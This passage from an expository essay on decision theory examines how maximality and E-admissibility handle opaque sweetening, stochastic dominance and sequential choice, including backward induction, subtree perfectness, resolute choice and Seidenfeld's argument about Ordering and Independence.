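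Levi also responds to Stephen Leeds's objection that the cross-product rule is sensitive to how finely the agent divides up outcomes. Suppose an agent values a holiday at exactly 5. If it instead treats the holiday as two outcomes, skiing and the beach, it may find that one is worth 10 and the other 0 but be unsure which. If the chance of skiing is between 0.3 and 0.7, the holiday's expected value can be anything from 3 to 7. Both rules require the agent to choose the holiday over a sure 4 when it treats the holiday as one outcome, but permit either choice when it treats the holiday as two.

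### Opaque sweetening

Lotteries over incomparable outcomes raise another problem, even when the chances are known. Hare's *Take the sugar* poses it for items that, like Chang's two careers, remain unranked after a small improvement to either. In a version from Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a fair coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes contains a skiing holiday and which a beach holiday. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box.

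| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular | Beach | Skiing |

The agent cannot rank the two holidays, and adding $20 to either one does not change that. But every function in its utility set ranks each holiday with $20 above the same holiday without it. Under each function u, the larger box has an expected utility of ½u(skiing + $20) + ½u(beach + $20), and the regular box has ½u(beach) + ½u(skiing). The larger box is therefore better under every function, so both maximality and E-admissibility require choosing it. Doody counts Levi's and Sen's approaches to unsettled values, and Hare's "prospectism", among those that lead to this verdict. Prospectism permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under some coherent completion of the agent's preferences, so it is a form of E-admissibility.

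Bales and colleagues think the agent may take either box. They defend Competitiveness, the principle that an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The agent does not prefer skiing and $20 to the beach if the coin landed heads, or the beach and $20 to skiing if it landed tails, so the box without the $20 is permissible. An agent that looked inside both boxes could take either, so it is hard to see why it must take the one with the $20 while they are closed.

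Competitiveness is more permissive than maximality because it allows the agent to use a different utility function in each state, while maximality requires a single function for each comparison between two lotteries. Under competitiveness, the agent can defend the regular box with one function for heads, which favours the beach, and another for tails, which favours skiing.

Hare argues, in part, that the $20 is a reason to take the larger box and that there is no comparable reason to take the regular one. Bales and colleagues reply that adding up separate reasons can mislead. In their example, two boxes offer equal chances of a voucher for suits, a voucher for casual clothes and a free suit, and only the right-hand box contains a dollar. But only the left-hand box might contain both the casual-clothes voucher and the suit, a combination the agent values far more than anything else. This is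 a fair criticism of Hare's argument, but it doesn't apply to either rule, because both evaluate whole outcomes. If every utility function makes a suit worth much more alongside casual clothes than alongside more suits, both rules require the left-hand box.

Bales and colleagues also find it odd that the requirement to take the sweetened box disappears when the chances are uneven. Suppose the sweetened box has only a 1/6 chance of containing the skiing holiday. The regular box is then better under any function that values skiing at more than $30 above the beach, so both rules may permit it. This seems right, since the regular box offers a much better chance of skiing, and the agent has not ruled out caring a great deal about skiing.

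### Stochastic dominance

The appeal to what a better-informed agent would prefer is weaker than it looks, because an agent cannot always adopt the attitudes it knows it would have with full information. Francis and Gustafsson imagine two bets on a fair coin. One pays a sweetened prize on heads and the plain prize on tails, and the other does the reverse. The agent knows that it would not be indifferent between the bets if it saw how the coin landed, but it should be indifferent now. A defender of Competitiveness therefore needs to explain why a lack of preference is an exception.

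Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the sweetened box. They assume that preferences are transitive and that an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which they have the same result. They also assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, the agent is indifferent to swapping them between two equally likely states. The four gambles below depend on three equally likely states.

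| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by a swap between poison and a piece of fruit. Since either fruit is better than poison in every respect, the agent is indifferent at each step, and by transitivity it is indifferent between G1 and G4. But G1 and G4 differ only in swapping the apple and the orange, so the agent must be indifferent to that swap too, even if it cannot rank the fruits. By the same reasoning, an agent that cannot rank the two holidays should be indifferent between the boxes before anyone adds the $20, and should prefer the larger box afterwards.

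This argument does not assume that the agent can compare apples with oranges, or skiing with the beach. Someone who wants to keep Competitiveness has to give up one of its assumptions, and Doody thinks it should be transitivity.

Francis and Gustafsson present their conclusion as a defence of Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. Their wording of the principle is too strong. For each possible outcome, it compares the two gambles' chances of yielding something at least as preferred. Suppose one coin toss yields either both holidays or death, and another yields either skiing or the beach. Each toss has a 1/2 chance of yielding something at least as preferred as skiing, because the beach is not at least as preferred as skiing. Likewise, each has a 1/2 chance of yielding something at least as preferred as the beach. Only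 the first toss can yield both holidays, so the principle as worded requires the agent to prefer it, despite its 1/2 chance of death.

The principle should also compare the chances of getting something at least as preferred as at least one of several outcomes. The first toss has a 1/2 chance of yielding at least one of the holidays, and the second is certain to do so, so the absurd verdict no longer follows. The sweetened box still passes this stricter test. Both rules satisfy the corrected principle because expected utility satisfies it under each function.

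Doody offers a harder case for both rules. The agent can pay $2.50 for the sweetened box, or roll a die and get the regular box on a 1 and the sweetened box for free on any other number. If it rolls, then whatever happens, it will not prefer what it would have got by paying, and five times out of six it will be $2.50 better off. If utility is linear in money, both rules still require it to pay, because paying adds $17.50 to the value of an unsweetened box and rolling adds only $16.67 on average. Doody thinks that defenders of views with this result should explain it. One explanation is that $2.50 is a good price for avoiding a 1/6 chance of missing out on $20. A defender of Competitiveness will answer that missing the $20 is no loss if the agent gets a different holiday that it does not consider worse. But under expected utility, gains in one state can offset losses in another, and an agent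 that accepts this for each of its utility functions has no reason to stop when the functions disagree about the holidays.

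## Choosing a plan and choosing step by step

Every choice so far has been from a single menu. An agent that faces several choices in a row can apply the same rule in two ways, and the results may differ.

A decision tree represents a problem that may involve several choices. It has choice points, where the agent picks a branch, and chance points, where an event determines the next branch. Each path ends in a result. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent might reach. Once the agent has fixed a plan, the result depends only on the state of the world, so each plan is an option and all the plans together form a menu. The agent can apply maximality or E-admissibility to that menu, pick a permissible plan and carry it out. Or it can choose step by step, applying the rule at each choice point to the options available then.

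For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the two methods agree as long as no branch has a probability of zero.

### Buying a weather forecast

Huntley and Troffaes also let the Lake District walker buy a newspaper before deciding whether to take the waterproof. The newspaper costs c units of utility, and its forecast is either rain or dry weather. There are six plans. In two of them, the walker skips the newspaper and either takes or leaves the waterproof. In the other four, the walker buys the newspaper, and the plans differ in whether the walker takes the waterproof after each forecast.

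Suppose first that the walker has precise probabilities. The newspaper will forecast rain with probability 0.6. The chance of rain is 0.7 after that forecast and 0.2 after a dry one, so the overall chance of rain is 0.5. The standard way to solve the tree is backward induction, which starts at the last choice points and replaces each with the highest expected utility available there. After a forecast of rain, it is best to take the waterproof, which is worth 11.5 − c. After a dry forecast, it is best to leave it, which is worth 17 − c. Buying the newspaper is therefore worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 − c = 13.7 − c. Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof and leaving it are each worth 12.5, so the walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2.

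A walker with a credal set cannot do this, because no single number sums up what a choice point is worth. Huntley and Troffaes, building on work by Daniel Kikuti and colleagues, keep a set of surviving plans at each point instead:

1. At each of the last choice points, apply the rule to the options there, using probabilities conditional on what the agent will have learned by then. Discard whatever the rule forbids.
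2. Move back one point, assemble every plan that the surviving parts allow, and apply the rule to those.
3. Repeat until the start of the tree.

Now suppose the walker only partly trusts the figures above. Every function in the credal set gives them a weight of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 in any way over the four combinations of forecast and weather. As before, taking the waterproof and leaving it behind are equally good when the chance of rain is 0.5.

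| Choice point | Chance of rain | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| No newspaper | 0.45 to 0.55 | Take it, leave it |
| Forecast of rain | 0.59 to 0.75 | Take it |
| Dry forecast | 0.16 to 0.37 | Leave it |

Three of the six plans are left: buy the newspaper and follow its advice, take the waterproof without buying the newspaper, or leave the waterproof without buying the newspaper. Ignoring its price, following the newspaper is worth between 0.58 and 1.58 more than either of the other two plans. Under maximality, the walker must buy if the price is below 0.58 and must not buy if it is above 1.58. At prices in between, all three plans are permissible. Applying maximality to all six plans at once gives the same answer.

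E-admissibility and maximality give different results only when the newspaper's price is between 1.33 and 1.58. The newspaper's advantage over always taking the waterproof is greatest when the spare 0.1 of probability goes to a correct dry forecast, and its advantage over always leaving it is greatest when the 0.1 goes to a correct forecast of rain. No single probability function can give the full 0.1 to both. Splitting it evenly makes the smaller advantage as large as possible, and both are then 1.33. In that range of prices, buying is therefore maximal but, like h, not best under any function.

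The method saves work in larger trees, since a tree with n choices on every path has at least 2ⁿ plans. In another of Huntley and Troffaes's examples, a prospector can pay $10,000 to test a site before deciding whether to drill for oil. There are ten plans, but the method never compares more than three at once. Drilling is the only permissible choice after two of the three test results, and either choice is permissible after the most pessimistic one. That result has a probability of at most 0.222, and drilling after it has an expected loss of at most $9,610, so the test can save at most about $2,100. Both rules require the prospector to drill without testing. If the credal set is very wide, however, few plans drop out early and the method saves little work.

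### Why backward induction works for these rules

Huntley and Troffaes prove that their method finds exactly the permissible plans in every tree, for both maximality and E-admissibility, if every function in the credal set gives every state a positive probability. They also identify four conditions on a rule that are jointly necessary and sufficient for the method to find exactly the permissible plans. Two of them together amount to path independence, which lets the agent discard options at one choice point before comparing the rest. A third is a technical condition on options that have the same results whenever some event happens.

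The fourth condition concerns chance points and is the one other rules tend to fail. Suppose the agent will reach a choice point only if event A happens, and the rule forbids option x there. The rule must then also forbid a plan in which the agent chooses x there, when the alternative plans differ from it only in the choice at that point.

Maximality meets this condition because it compares options by their difference in expected utility. If y beats x once A has happened, then replacing x with y in a plan raises the plan's expected utility under every function P, by P(A) times the advantage of y over x given A. What would happen without A is the same in both plans, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The same argument works for E-admissibility when applied to each function separately. P(A) has to be positive because a bad choice at a point the agent is sure not to reach doesn't lower a plan's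 expected utility.

Γ-maximin scores each plan separately, so results in other branches can affect the comparison. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) gives an example in which the probability of an event E is either 0.2 or 0.8, and another event, in effect a fair coin toss, decides what the agent faces. On heads, the agent may accept or decline a bet that wins 2 if E happens and loses 1 otherwise. On tails, it must take a bet that loses 1 if E happens and wins 2 otherwise.

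| | Lowest expected utility of accepting | Lowest expected utility of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, before the coin lands | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Choice after heads | −0.4 | 0 |

Before the toss, Γ-maximin requires the plan to accept, which is worth 0.5 whichever probability is right because the two bets offset each other. After heads, the second bet can no longer offset the first, and Γ-maximin requires declining. Backward induction therefore discards the plan that Γ-maximin ranks highest before the toss. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either accepting or declining, before and after the toss.

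Interval dominance fails for a similar reason. Suppose that on heads the agent chooses between a sure 1 and an option worth between 2 and 3, and on tails it receives something worth between 1 and 3. After heads, interval dominance forbids the sure 1. Before the toss, the plan to take the sure 1 is worth between 1 and 2, and the other plan is worth between 1.5 and 3, so the ranges overlap and both plans are permissible. Interval dominance can still be used as a first filter, as it is for single menus, because backward induction with it never discards a maximal plan.

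### Cake, ice cream and scones

Because backward induction works for both rules, an agent that carries out a permissible plan will never find that the rule forbids the plan's next step. But the rule may also permit other options at that step, including some that were in no permissible plan.

Huntley and Troffaes's main example has two choices. The agent can take scones, or turn them down and then choose between cake and ice cream. The agent's utility set contains two functions.

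| | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 3 | −3 |
| Ice cream | 1 | 1 |
| Scones | 2 | 2 |

Of the three plans, both rules permit either taking the scones or turning them down for cake. They forbid turning down the scones for ice cream, because both functions rank scones above ice cream. Once the scones are gone, however, both rules permit either cake or ice cream, since u2 ranks ice cream above cake.

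A rule has subtree perfectness if this never happens. At any choice point that some permissible plan reaches, the remaining parts of the permissible plans must be exactly the plans the rule would permit if the tree started there. The name adapts "subgame perfectness", game theorist Reinhard Selten's term for a similar property of strategies in games. Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, first called the property "factuality", because an agent whose rule lacks it may have to consider options it has already turned down.

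Unsettled beliefs produce the same pattern if we replace the cake with a bet worth 3 under one probability function and −3 under another, the ice cream with a sure payment of 1, and the scones with a sure payment of 2. No permissible plan includes the payment of 1, but both rules permit it once the payment of 2 is no longer available.

An agent with subtree perfectness can ignore everything that came before the present choice. If the tree changes halfway through, the agent has to reconsider only what is left of it.

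### Why subtree perfectness requires a complete ranking

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011) shows that no rule for incomplete preferences can have subtree perfectness. Any part of a menu can be offered only after an earlier choice, as cake and ice cream were. If a rule permits some options from that part when the whole menu is available, subtree perfectness requires it to permit exactly those options when the part stands alone. This amounts to properties α and β together, and both maximality and E-admissibility fail β.

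We can derive a ranking by counting x as at least as good as y if the rule permits x when only x and y are available. This ranking is complete because a rule always permits at least one option. To check that it is transitive, we suppose that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, and consider the menu of all three.

- If the rule permits z from the full menu, it must also permit y, as we can see by putting y and z behind an earlier choice.
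- If it permits y from the full menu, it must also permit x, by the same reasoning about x and y.
- The rule therefore permits x from the full menu in every case. By putting x and z behind an earlier choice, we find that it also permits x when only x and z are available.

A rule can rank every option and still lack subtree perfectness, as Γ-maximin does. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule is subtree perfect in every tree if it is subtree perfect in two simple kinds of tree, one where a single choice follows a chance event and one where a choice follows another choice. The table assumes that every event has a positive probability.

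| Rule | Subtree perfect when a choice follows a chance event? | When a choice follows another choice? | Does backward induction find the permissible plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximality | Yes | No | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Γ-maximin | Not always | Yes | Not always |
| Interval dominance | Not always | No | Not always |

Maximality and E-admissibility therefore cause no difficulty for an agent that makes one observation and then one choice, which is a common kind of problem. But choices that are permissible in separate branches may still combine into a forbidden plan. Suppose a fair coin settles which of two bets an agent may take. One wins 1 if E happens and loses 1 otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Declining costs 0.1, and P(E) is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each bet has an expected value between −0.2 and 0.2, so both rules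 let the agent decline whichever bet comes up. But under every probability function, a plan to accept whichever bet comes up is worth 0 and a plan to decline both is worth −0.1, so both rules forbid the plan to decline both. Subtree perfectness does not fail here, because each choice to decline is part of a permissible plan that declines one bet and accepts the other.

### Hammond's consequentialism

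The economist Peter Hammond used similar reasoning in 1988 to argue for expected utility. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* explains that his argument rests on two principles. The first, consistency, is subtree perfectness for an agent that chooses step by step. It means that what the agent may do at a choice point does not depend on the larger tree. The second, consequentialism, holds that only the available results matter, so if two trees offer the same results, the agent's choices should lead to the same results in both. Hammond shows that the two principles together require a complete ranking. They also require Independence where the tree includes known chances, and a form of the sure-thing principle where it does not.

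An agent with incomplete preferences can satisfy either principle by itself. If it applies maximality or E-admissibility to whole plans, the shape of the tree makes no difference, but its later choices may depend on options it has passed up. If it chooses step by step, it can ignore those options, but the shape of the tree matters. For example, it will never pick ice cream from a single menu of cake, ice cream and scones, but it might pick it when the choice comes in two stages.

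Hammond's argument therefore gives such an agent a reason to complete its preferences only if the agent has reason to accept both principles. This matters because a complete ranking is hard to justify without appealing to sequences of choices, as Huntley (2011) points out in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*. Consequentialism seems harder to give up than consistency. Giving it up means letting the order of the questions decide whether the agent ends up with something worse than scones, and an agent that cares only about what it eats has no obvious reason to do that. But giving up consistency means letting the scones affect the agent's choice after they are no longer available.

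### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Huntley compares three ways to handle a conflict between a plan and later choices, using Hammond's example of a potential addict. Someone can avoid a drug, or try it and then either stop or become addicted. At first, they would most like to try it once and stop, and would rather avoid it than become addicted. But after trying it, they will prefer to carry on.

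A naive chooser, whom Huntley calls "myopic", starts the plan that looks best now without considering whether they will complete it, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser predicts that they would not stop, and avoids the drug. A resolute chooser tries the drug once and then stops, because that was the plan.

The addict's preferences change along the way, whereas with cake, ice cream and scones only the available options change. The three ways of choosing can still lead to different results. A naive agent may turn down the scones intending to have cake, then apply its rule again at the second choice and take ice cream. A resolute agent that turns down the scones for cake will take the cake.

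A sophisticated agent needs to predict its own later choice, but its rule permits both cake and ice cream. It should take the scones if it knows that it would later take ice cream, but may turn them down if it knows that it would take cake. Seidenfeld proposed that an agent that cannot predict its later choice should treat it as a chance event, so that turning down the scones amounts to a lottery between cake and ice cream with entirely unknown chances. Under u1, that lottery is worth more than 2 if the chance of cake is above a half, so both rules let the agent turn down the scones, after which it may still take ice cream.

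Huntley finds another awkward result of Seidenfeld's method. Suppose an agent can choose between two incomparable options for free, or pay a small fee for the same choice. The method may permit paying, because the agent cannot rule out picking the worse option if the choice is free and the better one if it pays. Huntley finds this reasoning hard to dismiss but is uncomfortable with its conclusion. Requiring the agent to assume that it would choose the same way in both cases removes the problem here, but Huntley did not find a useful way to extend this requirement to more complicated decision trees.

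Being resolute avoids these problems if the agent has some reason to stick to its plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks of the agent's earlier and later selves as able to cooperate, so the later self may give something up to carry out the earlier self's decision. Huntley doubts that this can work for someone like the addict, because the later self wants something else and the earlier self can no longer do anything about it. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the later self has less reason to object, because it may have alternatives that are no worse than continuing with the plan, but none that are better under the rule being used. Huntley suggests that it might as well go along with the plan, as someone with no preference might defer to a friend.

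This is a good reason to think that sticking to the plan is reasonable, but it does not make it obligatory. At the second choice, both rules permit ice cream as well as cake. The agent has a reason to refuse the ice cream only if it considers the scones it turned down, which are no longer on the menu. Neither rule by itself requires the agent to stick to the plan that made its first step permissible. According to Huntley and Troffaes, only the agent's own resolution holds it to a plan, so one might accept the choice of a whole plan only when the agent cannot change its mind, for example because it has left instructions for other people to carry out.

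## Seidenfeld's argument for giving up Ordering and keeping Independence

Many theorists, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in their prospect theory, gave up Independence to allow for choices like those people make with Ellsberg's urn. In 1988, Seidenfeld argued that this was a mistake, because an agent that ranks every option but violates Independence runs into a problem when it makes a series of choices. An agent following Levi's theory avoids this problem.

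### Why foresight seems to be enough

The French economist Maurice Allais found a violation of Independence in which all the chances are known. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair offers an 11% chance of each option in the first, so Independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

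Rabinowicz (1995) puts these preferences into a decision tree in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*. On the first branch, the agent gets nothing unless an event with an 11% chance happens. If it does, the agent chooses between the million and the gamble. The second branch offers an 11% chance of the million, plus $10 whatever happens. A naive agent takes the first branch, planning to choose the gamble. But if the event happens, it prefers the million and takes that. It therefore ends up with what the second branch offered, minus the $10.

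A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the $10. But suppose the other branch instead offers a 10% chance of $5 million, minus a small fee, with no later choice. The sophisticated agent pays the fee, although it could have had the same gamble for free by waiting and choosing it later. Its defence is that the free plan was never feasible, because it would have taken the million when the time came. Seidenfeld's argument is meant to work even against agents with this foresight.

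### The argument

The argument has five parts:

1. **Ordering.** The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of its options.
2. **Feasibility.** The agent uses backward induction to work out which plans it would carry through, and chooses the best of those.
3. **Stability.** The ranking does not change as the agent moves through the tree.
4. **Substitution.** If we replace an option at a later choice point with one the agent finds equally good, the same plans remain permissible.
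5. **Failure of Independence.** The agent is indifferent between a and b, but prefers some mixture containing b to the same mixture containing a.

No agent can satisfy all five. Seidenfeld regards Substitution as a condition of coherence, so an agent with a complete ranking, foresight and stable values must obey Independence.

Γ-maximin shows how the conflict arises. When P(E) may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, Γ-maximin ranks f, which pays 1 if E happens, level with a sure 0.25. Mixing each with g, which pays 1 if E does not happen, breaks the tie. A fair coin toss between f and g has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever P(E) is, but a toss between the sure 0.25 and g may have an expected utility of only 0.25.

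Suppose the agent can take h, the sure 0.4, or toss the coin. On tails it gets g. On heads it faces a second choice, between f and nothing. In another version of the tree, a sure 0.25 replaces f.

| Second choice, after heads | What the agent would take | Lowest expected utility of tossing | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| f or nothing | f | 0.5 | Toss the coin |
| Sure 0.25 or nothing | Sure 0.25 | 0.25 | Take h |

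If the coin landed heads, the agent would be indifferent between keeping f and exchanging it for the sure 0.25. But if the exchange is made before the agent's first choice, it changes whether the agent tosses the coin. Seidenfeld counts this as sequential incoherence, because the first choice depends on a difference between two options that the agent knows it will regard as equally good when it has to choose between them.

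Allais's preferences lead to the same problem. Rabinowicz supposes that a sure sum of $600,000 or $700,000 would be as good as the gamble. An 11% chance of the gamble is better than an 11% chance of $1 million, but an 11% chance of the sure sum is clearly worse. So if an agent plans to take the gamble at a later choice point, replacing the gamble with the equally good sum can make the agent abandon the plan.

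Levi's theory avoids this problem because it does not treat f and the sure 0.25 as equally good. They have the same expected utility only when P(E) is exactly 0.25. Replacing one with the other may change what the agent does earlier, but Substitution does not forbid that. The *Editors' Note* to the 1988 debate in *Economics and Philosophy* says that Seidenfeld defended Levi's specific proposal, not every way of giving up Ordering.

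### Does Substitution beg the question?

McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, held instead that we should give up Independence and keep Ordering. According to Rabinowicz, he objected that Substitution is too close to Independence to support it. Anyone who violates Independence already denies that equally good prizes are interchangeable within a lottery, and it is unclear why they should accept the same principle at choice points after rejecting it at chance points. In the example, the agent values f more than the sure 0.25 as long as the coin might land tails, because f does well exactly when g does badly.

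This objection is serious, but once the coin has landed heads, g is no longer possible, so f has nothing left to offset. McClennen answers with resolute choice, in which the agent adjusts its later preferences to fit the plan it chose, so f keeps the value it had as part of that plan. *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), also by Rabinowicz, defends "wise choice", in which the agent uses foresight but may also adjust its preferences to its plan.

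In the example, f and the sure 0.25 are tied after heads, so a resolute agent who has both available can keep to its plan without taking an option that is worse by Γ-maximin. But suppose f pays 0.05 less in each state. After heads, an agent using Γ-maximin now strictly prefers the sure 0.25, because the reduced f may be worth only 0.2. Before the toss, the agent strictly prefers the plan to take the reduced f, which is worth at least 0.475, to the plan to take the sure payment, which may be worth only 0.25. A resolute agent therefore has to take the reduced f after heads, against the preference it would otherwise have at that point.

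In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) uses a small worsening of this kind to argue for Independence without assuming Substitution. The main assumption is that a rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers another available one. In the example, the agent breaks this rule whatever it does. If it takes the sure payment after heads, it follows the plan it liked less before the toss, and if it takes the reduced f, it goes against its preference after heads.

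A sophisticated agent will reply that the plan to take the reduced f was not available. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent could follow it intentionally, even if the agent would not, while Seidenfeld's feasibility condition requires that the agent would carry it through. So Gustafsson avoids the charge of begging the question only by asking more of the agent than Seidenfeld does.

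Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, opposed any weakening of expected utility theory. His consequentialist argument supports both Ordering and Independence, and he also used a sequence of choices as a counterexample to Levi's rule. Seidenfeld therefore had to defend rejecting Ordering against Hammond, while also defending Independence against McClennen.

### The disputed proof

In the same issue, Seidenfeld (1988), in *Rejoinder*, tried to meet McClennen's objection by deriving Substitution from Ordering and Feasibility, for an agent with stable values. Suppose that after heads the agent can choose between f and the sure 0.25. It has two plans that involve tossing the coin, one for each, and a third option at the start that is worse than either plan. The proof then goes as follows:

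1. Since f and the sure 0.25 are equally good, both are permissible after heads.
2. The two plans are otherwise identical, so both are permissible at the start, while the third option is not.
3. By Ordering, two options that are permissible on the same menu are equally good, so the agent is indifferent between the plans.
4. By Ordering again, equally good plans are interchangeable on every menu, so Substitution holds.

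Rabinowicz argues that the second step does not follow, because whether both plans are permissible depends on what the agent expects to do when it reaches a tie. He considers several possibilities. His example uses Allais's prizes but has the same structure as the one with f and g.

Perhaps the agent will carry out any plan it has started unless it has a reason to depart from it. Both plans are then feasible. But the plan to take f is worth 0.5, while the plan to take the sure payment may be worth only 0.25. Only the plan to take f is permissible, so the second step fails.

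The agent might instead think it is equally likely to take either option after heads. It then cannot count on completing either plan. At the start it can only decide to toss the coin and see what it does. Neither plan is feasible, so neither is permissible, and the second step fails again.

The proof does better if a plan counts as feasible whenever the agent might carry it out. Rabinowicz thinks the agent should then value the plan by what it can expect after starting it, allowing for the chance that it will depart from the plan. If the two options are equally likely after heads, tossing the coin has a lowest expected utility of 0.375, whichever plan the agent has in mind. Both plans are permissible as long as the third option is worth less than 0.375.

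This saves the second step but gives up Ordering. Suppose the third option is a sure 0.3. Both plans are better than it when f and the sure 0.25 are both available after heads. If we remove f, the plan to take the sure 0.25 is worth only 0.25, and the agent should take the 0.3. If we remove the sure 0.25 instead, the value of the plan to take f rises to 0.5. The value of a plan now depends on what else will be available later, so we have no reason to expect a single ranking of plans to hold for every menu.

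### Stable indifference

Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, answered that an agent with these preferences cannot keep its indifference stable. His argument relies on tie-breaking rules, which he thinks are necessary to reveal indifference even in a single choice. When the agent uses backward induction, its preference between the two mixtures must change its attitude to a and b at some choice points. If the agent in the example always takes f after heads and would not take the sure 0.25, it is natural to suspect that it no longer regards the two as equally good.

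In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz (2000) replied by clarifying what it takes for preferences to be stable. His first interpretation of the tie does not seem to require any change in preference. Someone may finish what they started whenever they lose nothing by it, without preferring what they choose. For example, a shopper might buy the brand on their shopping list even if they don't think it is better than the one beside it.

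*The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts* (Seidenfeld 2000) gives a second answer, using acts that go ahead only if some chance event happens. "Take f if the coin lands heads, otherwise g" is a called-off act, because tails calls f off. If the agent does not care about the coin for its own sake, its present preference between f and the sure 0.25 should match its preference on the supposition that the coin lands heads. If its preferences are also stable over time, it should still have that preference after the coin lands heads. Seidenfeld uses these links between preferences to construct two called-off acts that are both permissible in the same sequential decision, even though the agent strictly prefers one to the other.

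In the example, the agent may take either f or the sure 0.25 after heads, so it may end up following either plan. But before the toss it strictly prefers the plan to take f. This seems to me a clearer way to put the complaint than swapping options between trees, because both plans belong to the same tree. The complaint still assumes that the agent may take either option after heads. An agent that breaks ties by following its plan will never take the sure 0.25 after planning to take f.

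Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), argues that the central question is how to model an agent's future choices between branches when the agent is indifferent between them, and that this makes Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than others had thought. Steele also considers ways to resist its conclusions. Because Steele offers a separate sure-loss argument in support of Hammond's aims, Seidenfeld's argument matters most to people who are unmoved by sure losses.

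The example shows that much depends on the model. Suppose the agent can either take h or toss the coin, and if the coin lands heads, can choose f or the sure 0.25.

| What the agent expects to do after heads | Lowest expected utility of tossing | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Take f, as planned | 0.5 | Toss the coin |
| Take either, with equal chances | 0.375 | Take h |
| Take either, with unknown chances | 0.25 | Take h |

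The last row uses Seidenfeld's proposal for an agent that cannot predict its later choice. Such an agent would pay up to 0.1 to have someone remove the sure 0.25 from the second menu, even though it will regard the sure 0.25 as exactly as good as f. This is harder to defend than paying to avoid a choice in the Allais case, because there the agent knew it would prefer the option that spoiled its plan, and here it only might pick that option.

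If an agent maximizes expected utility, it makes no difference how it will choose between tied options, because they contribute the same amount to a plan. An agent that violates Independence has to rely on itself to break ties in the right direction. This is a modest form of resoluteness, and it seems reasonable to allow it. But if we do, the 1988 argument refutes only those sophisticated agents that violate Independence and cannot rely on themselves in this way.

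### Does maximality pass the same test?

Seidenfeld compared theories like Γ-maximin with Levi's theory, but his test can also be applied to maximality. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a and b only if they have the same expected utility under every function in its credal set. Let A be the event that brings the agent to the choice point where a is available. Replacing a with b there, as in backward induction, changes the plan's expected utility under any function P by P(A) times the difference between the expected utilities of b and a given A. If that difference is zero under every P, the plan's expected utility doesn't change under any P. Its comparisons with rival plans therefore stay the same, so maximality permits it after the swap exactly when it did before.

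The later choice causes no problem either. Maximality permits b then exactly when it would have permitted a, so the agent has no reason to revise its expectations about what it will do. If both are available, the plan has the same expected utility under each function however the agent chooses between them. E-admissibility passes the test for the same reason.

This derivation does not seem to be in print for maximality, although some of its parts are. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) includes both maximality and E-admissibility among the rules it calls coherent. *Exchangeable choice functions* (2017) defines a rule as respecting a given set of indifferences if it groups options that differ only by something indifferent into classes, and permits either all the available members of a class or none. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* comes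 closer to the sequential part. Its "mixture property" is a form of Independence for plans that differ only in what happens after some event, and resembles McClennen's version of Independence for choices. Maximality satisfies the mixture property when every event has a positive probability.

Γ-maximin must treat f and the sure 0.25 as indifferent, because it ranks them equally and, under Ordering, two options that rank equally are indifferent. It therefore cannot restrict indifference to options with the same expected utility under every function. With that restriction it would pass too, because swapping such options leaves the lowest expected utility of each plan unchanged. This answers the objection that the argument depends entirely on how indifference is defined. The small-improvement test confirms that Γ-maximin treats f and the sure 0.25 as indifferent. If the sure payment rises to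 0.26, Γ-maximin requires the agent to take it instead of f. Maximality permits either option before and after the increase, which is a sign that the agent could not compare them.

An economist who identifies preference with choice may still say that an agent is indifferent whenever it is permitted to choose either option. Maximality fails on that definition. When f is available after heads, tossing the coin is worth 0.5 under every function, so maximality forbids h. When the sure 0.25 replaces f, tossing is worth between 0.25 and 0.5, so maximality permits h. E-admissibility gives the same verdicts, so Levi's theory would fail as well. But the inference from "both are permissible" to "both are equally good" requires Ordering, which these agents have given up.

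The 1988 argument therefore supports maximality as much as E-admissibility. In *Decisions Without Ordering*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) show why the two rules are hard to separate on these grounds. They find that Independence is needed to prevent a form of guaranteed loss in sequential problems. When they drop Ordering and hold utilities fixed, they get a set of probability functions, and a preferred gamble has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Both rules respect those preferences. Seidenfeld's later test about paying for irrelevant information, which De Bock and de Cooman develop, does favour E-admissibility over maximality.

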